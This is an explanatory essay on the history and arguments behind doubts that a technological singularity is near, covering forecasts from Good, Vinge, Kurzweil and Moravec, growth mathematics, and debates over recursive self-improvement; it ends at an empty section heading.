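# Why many AI researchers doubt that the technological singularity is near

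## What the singularity claim says, and what its doubters deny

The technological singularity is a conjectured point after which machine intelligence grows so fast that people can no longer foresee or steer human affairs. The usual proposed mechanism is a loop in which a machine that is good enough at designing machines builds a better one, which then builds a better one still. Forecasters have predicted dates for the singularity since the 1960s, and in 2026 several heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, declared that it had begun. Many people who build and study AI systems disagree. A good number of them accept that machines may one day match human intelligence, but doubt that this will happen soon or that runaway growth would follow.

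### Four versions of the claim

The term "singularity" comes from *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, human life could not go on in its familiar form. Later writers often print the sentence as von Neumann's own, but it is Ulam's summary of the conversation, and it doesn't mention intelligent machines. Mark Fisher and John Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the idea further back to the American historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction and expected progress to look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

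The statistician I. J. Good introduced machines to the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that this machine could design better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but partly right to expect that it would be made of vast artificial neural circuitry.

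If people build a machine that is a better designer than they are, it can probably improve on their work, and therefore on itself. Good's argument supports that first improvement, but an explosion needs later improvements to keep coming without shrinking or slowing, and nothing in his definition guarantees that.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, accepted Good's runaway but emphasized how unpredictable its results would be. He called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He had noticed that writers who tried to extrapolate carefully were running into an opaque wall across the future. Without superhuman intelligence, he thought, there would be only a glut of technical riches and no singularity. That intelligence might come from AI, computer networks, close links between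 people and computers, or biology. He wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, described technical progress as a smooth trend. He estimated that the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. In questions and answers about the book, Kurzweil set the singularity at 2045, a date based heavily on the growth of computing hardware, and predicted that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, objected that this threshold looks arbitrary, because it is unclear why the changes Kurzweil predicted for the early 2030s would not already count as a profound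 disruption.

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that the modest forms of these versions support each other, but the strong forms contradict each other. Someone who describes the year 2099 by extending today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts Vinge, who held that nobody can see that far. Such a forecast also contradicts Good, since progress should depart from the old trend once machines take over the research. Evidence against Kurzweil's curve therefore need not weaken the case for Good's loop, and decades of rapid ordinary progress would still be possible if the loop failed to sustain itself.

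### What a person can believe without believing in a singularity

Four terms are often confused. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. Fisher and Severini set a much lower bar, asking only for human-level intelligence "across a range of different tasks". Superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Both terms describe a level of ability, whereas an intelligence explosion is a process in which Good's loop runs ever faster. The singularity is the resulting break in human affairs. The philosopher David Chalmers observed in *The Singularity* that people now often use "singularity" for the explosion itself, which makes the two easy to confuse.

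A researcher can expect AGI by 2035 and still expect no singularity. Suppose AGI arrives and companies use a million copies of it for AI research. If the remaining problems get harder as quickly as the workforce grows, progress continues at about the same pace. Superintelligence could also arrive after forty years of steady improvement, without an intelligence explosion.

### Exponential growth and the kind that reaches infinity

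Exponential growth is the less extreme of two kinds of fast growth, though "exponential" is the usual word for runaway progress. The table shows three quantities growing from 1.

| Time *t* | Linear: 1 + *t* | Exponential: 2^*t* | Hyperbolic: 1/(1 − *t*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.87 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | no finite value |
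| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | – |
| 30 | 31 | about 1.07 billion | – |

The linear and exponential columns are hard to tell apart up to *t* = 1, but by *t* = 30 the difference is enormous. Kurzweil complains that forecasters see a short stretch of an exponential curve, mistake it for a straight line, and project the line. Yet the exponential column has a finite value at every date. It doubles once per unit of time forever, and no moment on the curve is special.

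The hyperbolic column doubles faster each time. Its first doubling takes half a unit, the next takes a quarter, then an eighth, and because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, infinitely many doublings occur before *t* = 1. In exponential growth, a quantity *x* increases at a rate proportional to *x* (d*x*/d*t* = *kx*), while for 1/(1 − *t*) the rate is proportional to the square of *x* (d*x*/d*t* = *x*²). Any power of *x* above 1 makes the quantity reach infinity in a finite time. With *x* to the power 1.1, this takes ten units of time instead of one.

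In Good's loop, hyperbolic growth means that a machine twice as capable needs half as long to double its capability again. If each doubling takes the same time however capable the machine has become, growth is only exponential. It can be slower still if good ideas get scarce enough. For example, if the speed of increase follows the square root of *x*, the quantity is (1 + *t*/2)², which has reached only 36 at *t* = 10. The machine is still improving itself, and each improvement helps with the next, but there is no explosion. Much of the technical dispute about self-improvement is over which power of *x* the speed of increase follows.

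No physical quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbola that fits some data will fail before the date at which it predicts infinity, either because growth hits a limit or because something else changes. Kurzweil illustrates the word "singularity" with the function 1/*x* near zero, but concedes that the growth rates of technology will stay finite. His smooth trend has no singularity in the mathematical sense. To argue that it leads to a break in history, he needs either a threshold of human comprehension or a version of Good's loop, and he uses both.

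### How developers make a language model

The current argument is mostly about large language models, which are neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic that depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A big model has hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and training sets them in two main stages.

In pretraining, developers split an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes an error, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The error is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.61 if it was one in a hundred. The program adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The parameters come to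 encode whatever regularities help with prediction, including those of grammar and chemistry, without anyone programming them in. Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to understanding.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers usually train it next on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can be a second model that imitates human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, a check of the final result. Reasoning models are trained with such checks. They work through intermediate steps before answering, and training favours the steps that led to correct results. The method is powerful because automatic checking takes little effort, but its reliance on checking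 also explains a common worry that the gains will carry over poorly to work that has no answer key. After training, the parameters normally stay fixed, so a model in daily use does not build up lasting skill from experience as an employee does.

Compute is the amount of calculation involved, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. As a rule of thumb, pretraining takes six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Scaling means using more compute, more data and larger networks while changing the method little. It appeals to forecasters because, if capability keeps rising with compute, they can use budgets and chip deliveries to estimate when advances will come. If it stops, the timing will depend on discoveries that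 nobody can schedule.

### Four steps, and who doubts each

The statement that the singularity is near, as people argue for it today, bundles four claims:

1. Present methods, meaning language models with more scaling and more reinforcement learning, reach general intelligence.
2. They do so soon, within years and not many decades.
3. The resulting system then speeds up its own improvement, and the effect does not fade.
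4. The gains reach the wider world quickly.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, rejects the claim about present methods. He has argued for years that learning to predict text will not produce human-level intelligence, and that machines need a world model, an internal representation of how things behave that they can use to plan. Someone can hold this view and still be very optimistic about AI in general, because the different design LeCun wants might arrive quickly or slowly.

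Doubts about timing are easier to state but harder to test. In 2018, the writer Martin Ford asked AI researchers for the year by which AGI would have at least a 50% chance of arriving. The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered 2200, and Kurzweil answered 2029. An answer like Brooks's allows that AGI is possible, but rests on a judgement that impressive performances mislead people about general competence. Rapid progress since 2018 has weakened the case for such distant dates more than it has weakened any argument about what happens after AGI.

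Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, is the best-known doubter on self-improvement. He argues, among other things, that its returns may diminish. Yudkowsky's essay likens the condition for an explosion to that for a nuclear chain reaction, in that each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, the chain dies out after a total of ten improvements, including the first. If it is above 1, the chain grows until something physical stops it. A small change in this average can therefore change the outcome, and no one has measured it well.

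How soon an explosion could start also depends on what the loop has to include. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion that needs only better software, one that also needs better chip designs, and one that also needs AI to speed up chip production. Software has the shortest delays and new chip factories the longest, so an explosion that has to wait for factories would be slower to start. Vinge himself described how the loop might fail. Engineers would be unable to automate complex design work, hardware would level off, and the world would be left with very powerful machines that never "wake up". He thought people would probably look back on that period as a golden age and as an end of progress.

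Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread only as fast as organisations, laws and habits change, as electricity did, even if laboratory systems improve much faster. For example, a drug designed in an afternoon would still need a clinical trial. Optimists reply that a sufficiently capable AI would find ways around many such delays, which is more plausible for some delays than for others.

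A doubter needs to reject only one of the four claims, but mild doubts about each can also make the conclusion unlikely. Someone who gives each claim a 70 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all four together about 24 per cent. Fisher and Severini see the whole disagreement as more about history and philosophy than technology. That description fits the dispute over long-run trends better than the other disputes, because researchers can measure whether models improve with compute, how much they speed up research and how fast firms adopt them.

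The chain is the usual route to a singularity, but other routes are possible, which favours the optimists. A system far short of general intelligence might still be excellent at AI research. The loop could then start before anybody has built AGI, and it might produce the new methods that LeCun thinks are necessary.

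## 1965 to 2011: early predictions, faster chips and the missing software

Between Good's 1965 paper and the first big successes of deep learning (the training of large neural networks) around 2012, the case for a near singularity rested mostly on computer hardware. Forecasters relied on the falling price of calculation, which was easy to plot, because nobody could predict when someone would work out how to program intelligence. They could estimate the brain's operations per second, extend the price trend to find the year in which a cheap computer would match that speed, and assume that suitable programs would be available at about the same time.

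The roboticist Hans Moravec did much to develop this argument, which began as a minority view. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, thought the computers of the early 1970s were already fast enough. McCarthy thought the field lacked theory and joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. But Moravec's own computer, which ran about a million instructions per second (1 MIPS), was much too slow even for his work on simple stereo vision. He concluded that such machines were far from able to do the work of a whole nervous system.

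### From the retina to a date

To estimate how far beyond, Moravec needed a part of the nervous system whose job engineers could already program. He chose the retina. The calculation by Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, has four steps:

1. The retina has about a million output fibres. Each reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second.
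2. A robot vision program spends about 100 instructions on one such report. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.
4. Computer performance in the late 1990s seemed to be doubling every 12 months. Extending the trend, Moravec expected a machine costing about $1,000 to reach 10¹⁴ in the 2020s.

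Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is the shakiest step, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much calculation per cubic centimetre as the retina. In the 1980s Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons instead, and got 10¹³. He also conceded that 10¹⁴ allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which is probably too few to simulate a real one. His figure is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. As a check, he noted that the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the power he assigned to a brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, but nobody had measured this.

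Kurzweil used the same method in 2005 and estimated that matching a human brain would take 10¹⁶ operations per second, and copying a particular person's brain perhaps 10¹⁹. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach 10¹⁶ operations per second by around 2020.

Both forecasts project some version of Moore's law into the future. Strictly, the law is the observation by Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. He put the interval at one year in 1965 and at two years in 1975. People often apply the law to computer power in general, with a doubling time of 18 months. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), counts 33 such doublings in roughly fifty years, about a ten-billion-fold increase.

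The table below shows the year in which $1,000 would buy enough computing power to match each estimate of the brain's computing power. It starts from a round figure of 10⁸ operations per second for $1,000 in 1997.

| Operations per second | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (Moravec, 1988) | 2014 | 2022 | 2030 |
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec, 1998) | 2017 | 2027 | 2037 |
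| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil, 2005) | 2024 | 2037 | 2050 |
| 10¹⁹ (Kurzweil, to copy one person's brain) | 2034 | 2052 | 2070 |

A thousandfold increase in computing power takes about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If a forecaster's estimate of the brain's computing power is too low by a factor of 1,000, correcting it delays the predicted date by only ten years when power doubles annually, or twenty when it doubles every two years. The method was attractive because a forecaster could be badly wrong about the brain and still predict roughly the right decades. But the doubling time matters about as much, and the two errors can add up. The dates in the table run from 2014 to 2070.

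### Would the trend last?

The physicist Theodore Modis thought that Kurzweil had mistaken the early part of an S-curve for an exponential. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) starts from the logistic equation, in which growth is proportional both to current size and to the room left to grow. For a quantity *x* with ceiling *M*, the equation is d*x*/d*t* = *αx*(1 − *x*/*M*), where *α* sets the speed. Growth looks exponential while *x* is small, because the bracket is close to 1, and slows toward zero as *x* approaches *M*.

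To estimate the ceiling, Modis argued that a trend must have completed roughly a tenth of its total growth by the time it seriously affects society. He looked at American oil production, world population and transistor counts, and placed the point of serious impact at between 7 and 13 per cent of the ceiling. From that point, a trend could grow by at most a factor of about 14, which is far too little for a singularity.

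The equation is sound, but estimates of the ceiling are mostly guesswork. When a process has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is about 15 per cent too high, a gap that might show up in good data. At 1 per cent of the ceiling the gap is only 1 per cent, so the data could fit a ceiling a hundred times today's level or a million times. Modis supported his one-tenth rule partly by comparison with tree seedlings, which rabbits can eat until the seedlings reach about a tenth of their final height. It's hard to see why this should apply to computers.

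His forecasts did badly too. He expected transistor counts to grow at most eightfold before levelling off in the late 2020s. Intel's largest processor of 2012 had about 3 billion transistors, so this implied a ceiling near 25 billion. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to stall at 33 per cent of the population for some years. By 2022 about two thirds of the world's population was online.

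In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil said that he had made the same point about S-curves. According to his law of accelerating returns, each computing technology levels off, but a new one takes over and the price of calculation keeps falling exponentially. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes in this way, and integrated circuits then replaced separate transistors. Modis had anticipated this argument and answered that a chain of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve. Kurzweil agreed that physics sets a final limit, but calculated that it allowed further improvement by a factor of trillions. The data they argued over can't show which of them placed the limit correctly.

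Modis later revisited his list of milestones in cosmic and human history in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. An exponential trend implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he found none. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because he decides what qualifies as a milestone, and others might well have included the rise of deep learning.

The rapid rise in clock speed (the number of steps a processor takes per second) ended in the early 2000s. Until then, each generation of smaller transistors could run at a lower voltage, so manufacturers could raise the clock speed without overheating the chip. Then leaking current kept them from lowering the voltage much further. Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz version of its Pentium 4 in 2004, and twenty years later the fastest desktop processors ran at only about 6 GHz. Manufacturers instead put several processors on each chip,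 which helps only with work that programmers can divide. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of processors can make it more than ten times faster.

Kurzweil's preferred measure, calculations per second per dollar, kept rising through the stall because parallel chips continued to get cheaper. Plans that relied on a single, ever faster processor no longer worked. Neural networks suited the new hardware unusually well, since training them consists mostly of huge matrix multiplications that divide easily among thousands of small processors. Present worries about chips and electricity have more to do with the size of the demand.

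### How the early dates have fared

Moravec's first dates were much earlier than the 2020s. In his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he argued that engineers could close a million-fold gap in computing power in ten years, and that machines might equal people "perhaps by the next decade". He later explained that he had imagined an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, but could see by the end of the 1970s that it wasn't going to happen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also drew on estimates of the brain's processing power in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which set out a case for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of this century.

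| Forecast | Date | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | By 2000 | Passed without one |
| Moravec, 1978: machines equal to people | Perhaps the 1980s | Passed without them |
| Moravec, 1988: 10¹³ operations per second for $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 | Reached |
| Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Moravec, 1998: 10¹⁴ operations per second for $1,000 | 2020s | Roughly reached |
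| Bostrom, 1998: superhuman AI | By about 2033 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005: 10¹⁶ operations per second for $1,000 | Around 2020 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 2005: the singularity | 2045 | Open |

The hardware entries are rough, because an "operation" can mean several things. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card that went on sale for $999 in January 2025, performs about 5.6 × 10¹³ operations per second at ordinary precision, and several times as many at the lower precision that suits neural networks. Moravec's hardware forecast was about right if we ignore the cost of the rest of the computer. Five years after the date Kurzweil gave, the card still fell short of his forecast by a factor of more than 100 at ordinary precision.

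Moravec's hardware forecast was about right, but this creates a problem for the rest of his argument. A home computer now has about the power he thought a human mind required, yet no program lets it do everything a person does. Either a mind needs more computing power than he estimated, or nobody has written the necessary software, or both.

### Enough hardware but no program

Critics had made this objection for years. In June 2008 the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published the opinions of well-known figures in a special issue on the singularity. The psychologist Steven Pinker saw no reason to expect one, and said that processing power is not "pixie dust" that magically solves every problem. Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who founded a company to study the brain, thought that an intelligent machine would have to learn each field through training, which takes time however fast the hardware is. Moore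 also called himself a sceptic. He said he didn't quite know why, but he thought there was much more to a human being than intellect.

Moravec expected the software to follow the hardware because it had done so until then. A robot could track a white line with 1 MIPS and follow a road with 100 MIPS. Programs running at 10 MIPS took about an hour to find objects in clutter, and he estimated that 10,000 MIPS would be enough to avoid the long wait. In a discussion that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998) hosts, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that if progress depends on the computer a typical researcher uses, one could speed it up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing all the others. This exposed a gap in Moravec's argument, because a correlation between computer power and results doesn't show how much the researchers contributed. Hanson's proposal seems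 less absurd now that a few companies concentrate enormous computing power on a small number of models.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves made the best-known version of the software objection in *Technology Review* in October 2011. They argued that reaching a singularity by 2045 would require programs to become smarter as well as faster, and that this would take a scientific understanding of human thought that researchers had barely begun to acquire. They expected a "complexity brake" to slow this work. In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more", because each closer look reveals more variation among neurons.

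AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* separates three routes that Allen and Greaves considered: understanding the brain in detail, copying it, or building something equivalent from scratch. They doubted that detailed understanding would come in time, because neuroscience advances through irregular discoveries rather than at a smooth exponential rate. Copying the brain doesn't avoid the problem, since a scan shows how the parts connect but not how they behave. According to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they compared this to trying to simulate a bird's flight from a complete diagram of its anatomy, which would not be enough. Building from scratch seemed just as remote, since AI research was not improving exponentially either.

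AI Impacts objects that Allen's argument depends on progress being too slow to reach the singularity by 2045, and that he offers no measurements to support this. Predicting whether slow progress will be enough by then also requires knowing how much is needed.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen and Greaves had cited only a 2001 essay of his and had apparently not read the book he wrote to answer such objections. He also argued that the brain can't be as intricate as they supposed, because its design has to fit into the genome. He put the relevant part of the genome at about 25 million bytes after compression, which would be small for a modern software product. Moravec had made a similar point in 1998. Because the brain has 100 billion neurons but the genome holds only a few billion bits, he inferred that the brain consists largely of regular structures that learning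 then trims into shape. The argument suggests that the initial design is fairly compact, but it is little help in estimating how long people will need to find it, since a short program can be extremely hard to discover.

Kurzweil's best evidence that software was improving comes from his reply to Modis. The mathematician Martin Grötschel had estimated that a production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988. By 2003 it took about one minute. Faster processors sped up the solution by a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms by a further factor of about 43,000. But the algorithms only had to find a precisely defined solution faster, and in 2011 nobody could specify general intelligence that precisely.

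### What the AAAI panel concluded

Few AI researchers shared Kurzweil's expectations at the time. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the field's long-term future. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, counting the two chairs. They included Margaret Boden, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975.

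In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The group that studied these questions wanted researchers to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Some members also asked for a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and for technical work on the forms it might take.

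This is good evidence of what leading researchers believed in 2009, but the interim report gives little explanation of why they believed it. The mood in the field probably influenced them, since the chairs mention that AI scientists openly called their progress somewhat disappointing. About five years later, Selman wrote in *Intelligence Explosion* that a good fraction of AI researchers had come to think progress was accelerating dramatically. He attributed this mainly to machine perception finally starting to work. Even so, the journalist John Markoff (2016) reported that most AI researchers still discounted an intelligence explosion.

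### Programs that nobody wrote

Machine perception started to work because of deep learning. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The network's error rate was about 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. Researchers had known the main ingredients since the 1980s. The main change since then was the amount of data and computing power. The network learned to recognise objects from 1.2 million labelled photographs, without hand-written rules, and the team trained it on two graphics cards made for video games.

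Language models undermine much of what Allen and Greaves said about software. They came from the pair's third route, building from scratch, and their developers did not first need a theory of human thought. The developers wrote a fairly short training program, which then set the models' parameters. Researchers still can't explain much of what happens inside the resulting networks, so something like the complexity brake may well apply to understanding intelligence, but it has not stopped people from building systems they don't understand.

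Hawkins was right that machines would need long training, but each machine doesn't need its own. Moravec pointed out in 1998 that robots, unlike animals, can copy what another robot has learned. He imagined large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's, that would process the training examples and pass on the result. GPT-3's figures fit this picture surprisingly well. Its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would take about a century on a machine with Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second and about five weeks on one a thousand times as powerful.

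The forecasts based on matching the brain had left out the computing power needed for training. Developers turned out to be able to create much of the missing software with computing power and data, so hardware mattered more than the critics of 2008 and 2011 had allowed. Pinker's objection still holds in a weaker form. Chips and text would not have produced GPT-3 without the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, and nobody could have predicted from trends in computer prices when it would be invented.

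### Late software could make a takeoff faster

Doubters usually treat missing software as a reason to expect a later and gentler transition. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010) that the transition might be later but more abrupt, because hardware keeps getting cheaper while programmers are stuck on the software.

Suppose that a human-level program needs 10¹⁴ operations per second, and that someone writes it in the same year that $1,000 first buys that much computing power. A company with $1 million to spend on computers can then run 1,000 copies, and the machine workforce grows only as fast as people can make or improve chips. If the program instead arrives fifteen years later, and computing power per dollar has doubled every 18 months, the same money runs about a million copies, so a huge workforce appears almost at once.

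Today's developers leave little hardware idle while they wait for ideas, but the machines that train a model can then run many copies of it, because training takes far more computing power than running one copy. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes, so the computing that trained GPT-3 could also have generated about 900 billion tokens. If the training had lasted a month, the same machines could in principle have spent the next month running some 35,000 copies, each writing ten tokens per second, though the real number would be lower because chips generate text less efficiently than they train. GPT-3 was also far too weak to do AI research, so running many copies would not have helped improve it. With a more capable model, the result would depend on how well the copies could divide the research among themselves and how quickly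 the remaining problems got harder.

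## 2010 to 2024: arguments that self-improvement would not run away

A million copies of a capable program could start an intelligence explosion only if they improved the program and the improved copies then did the same at least as quickly. Good had treated it as obvious that they would. In 2010 Chalmers divided the argument into premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion had to say which premise was wrong. Most later objections concern the last premise.

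### The case for an explosion

In Chalmers's terms, AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

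Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he is not arguing that the singularity is near. He wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. Each premise also allows for "defeaters", such as a war or a decision to stop, that keep capable systems from using their abilities.

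Chalmers gives two reasons for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to simulate a machine closely. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should manage it faster. He defines intelligence here by behaviour alone, so he can set aside whether such a system would be conscious.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Parents already produce human-level intelligence, but they have no easy way to make the next child much cleverer. Simulating a brain has the same drawback, since a more exact copy of a brain isn't a smarter one. Chalmers's argument requires an "extendible" method, which its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. He expected machine learning to qualify, and language models are evidence for this so far, because developers have improved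 them for years by extending much the same methods.

Chalmers argues for the third premise by mathematical induction. Suppose people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, and every machine can build a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. The forty-ninth machine is then over 100 times as intelligent as the people who built the first. This works only if a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. He considers this thesis the most promising part of the argument to challenge, and describes how it might fail if a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Compounded, that infinite sequence of gains comes to about 21 per cent.

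Chalmers offers little direct support for the thesis. He compares Alan Turing with an average person and says that a fairly small difference in design ability separated designing a computer from designing nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this is one data point from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design a computer. Both objections seem right. Chalmers has a partial answer to the first, because the thesis only has to hold until superintelligence is reached, which would take about fifty generations at 10 per cent improvement per generation.

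### Would a faster dog play chess?

The best-known list of objections comes from *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016). Despite the title, Walsh predicted superhuman AI in "30 or 40 years", between 2046 and 2056, and said that many of his colleagues expected the same. He denied only that exponential growth in intelligence would follow, and said people might have to program much of the improvement "painfully" themselves.

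His first argument adapts Vinge's remark that a dog with a faster brain still wouldn't play chess. He aims it at what Chalmers calls a speed explosion, an idea the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. Suppose researchers need two years to double the speed of computers, and human-level programs running on those computers then take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The programs then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

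In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, imagines a simulated society that speeds up together with its simulated surroundings. The inhabitants notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. Outside observers see activity that soon becomes too fast to follow, but no inhabitant has become any cleverer. If only the inhabitants speed up, they can think longer about each observation and should make better decisions, though there may be a limit to how much they can learn from the information they have.

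Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, answered Walsh point by point in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). He suggested that a dog might learn to play decent chess if it had thousands of years to practise, but admitted that this was speculation until somebody could simulate a dog. In earlier work he had partly agreed with Walsh, arguing that a system that acquires more memory gets better at its tasks but not at improving itself.

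Walsh is probably right that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess, but an intelligence explosion would start with something much better at research than a dog. A program with the skills of a good engineer, running a hundred times faster than a human, could do a century's thinking in a year without being any more intelligent than the engineer. Whether it could also do a century's research in that time depends on how long its experiments take.

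### Why the human level might matter

Walsh asks why an intelligence explosion should begin once machines pass human intelligence, as many descriptions assume. Intelligence ranges from cockroaches through mice to humans, and humans vary, so it isn't clear whether a machine would have to pass the average person or the cleverest who ever lived. He thinks Copernicus and Darwin should have taught us not to assume that we are special. Some proponents reply that humans are the only creatures able to design new intelligence. Walsh answers that this assumes what they need to prove, that humans are clever enough to design a machine that can start runaway self-improvement. He accepts that there may be a tipping point at some other level.

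Yampolskiy defends the human threshold with the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly what a universal computer can. But an ordinary laptop with unlimited memory is also a universal computer, and laptops have not started an intelligence explosion.

A better defence of human level as an important threshold is that humans currently direct AI research and supply most of its skill. Once machines can replace them, the number of researchers will depend on how many chips are available rather than on how many people universities train. Human level therefore matters because of the work humans do, whether or not the brain itself is special. The threshold is also blurred, because research consists of many tasks and machines will reach human level at some of them years before others.

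### Doing a task and improving at it

Walsh considered his third argument one of the strongest. He distinguished being intelligent enough to do a task from being able to improve one's intelligence at it, and accused Chalmers of confusing the two. Chalmers had written that if machine learning produced AI, people would probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm. Walsh saw no reason to expect this, because learning algorithms had improved slowly and often reached a level of performance on a task that no adjustment could raise. As of 2016, recent advances in speech and image recognition had come largely from more data and bigger networks, and a network that recognised speech better did nothing to improve deep learning. He added that people also find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to get better at learning in general.

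Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligent system is by definition better than humans at everything, including AI research. This reply is weak, because a definition can't show that further improvement is possible. He concedes that Walsh's objection is probably the strongest of the six.

The objection has since weakened for a different reason. Unlike speech recognisers, which had no skill that an AI researcher could use, language models write and test programs, which is a large part of the research. By 2026 the companies that build them were trying to measure how much this speeds up their own work. But a model that helps with research might still not help enough to keep the improvements coming, which is the subject of Walsh's fourth argument.

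### Two series of shrinking gains

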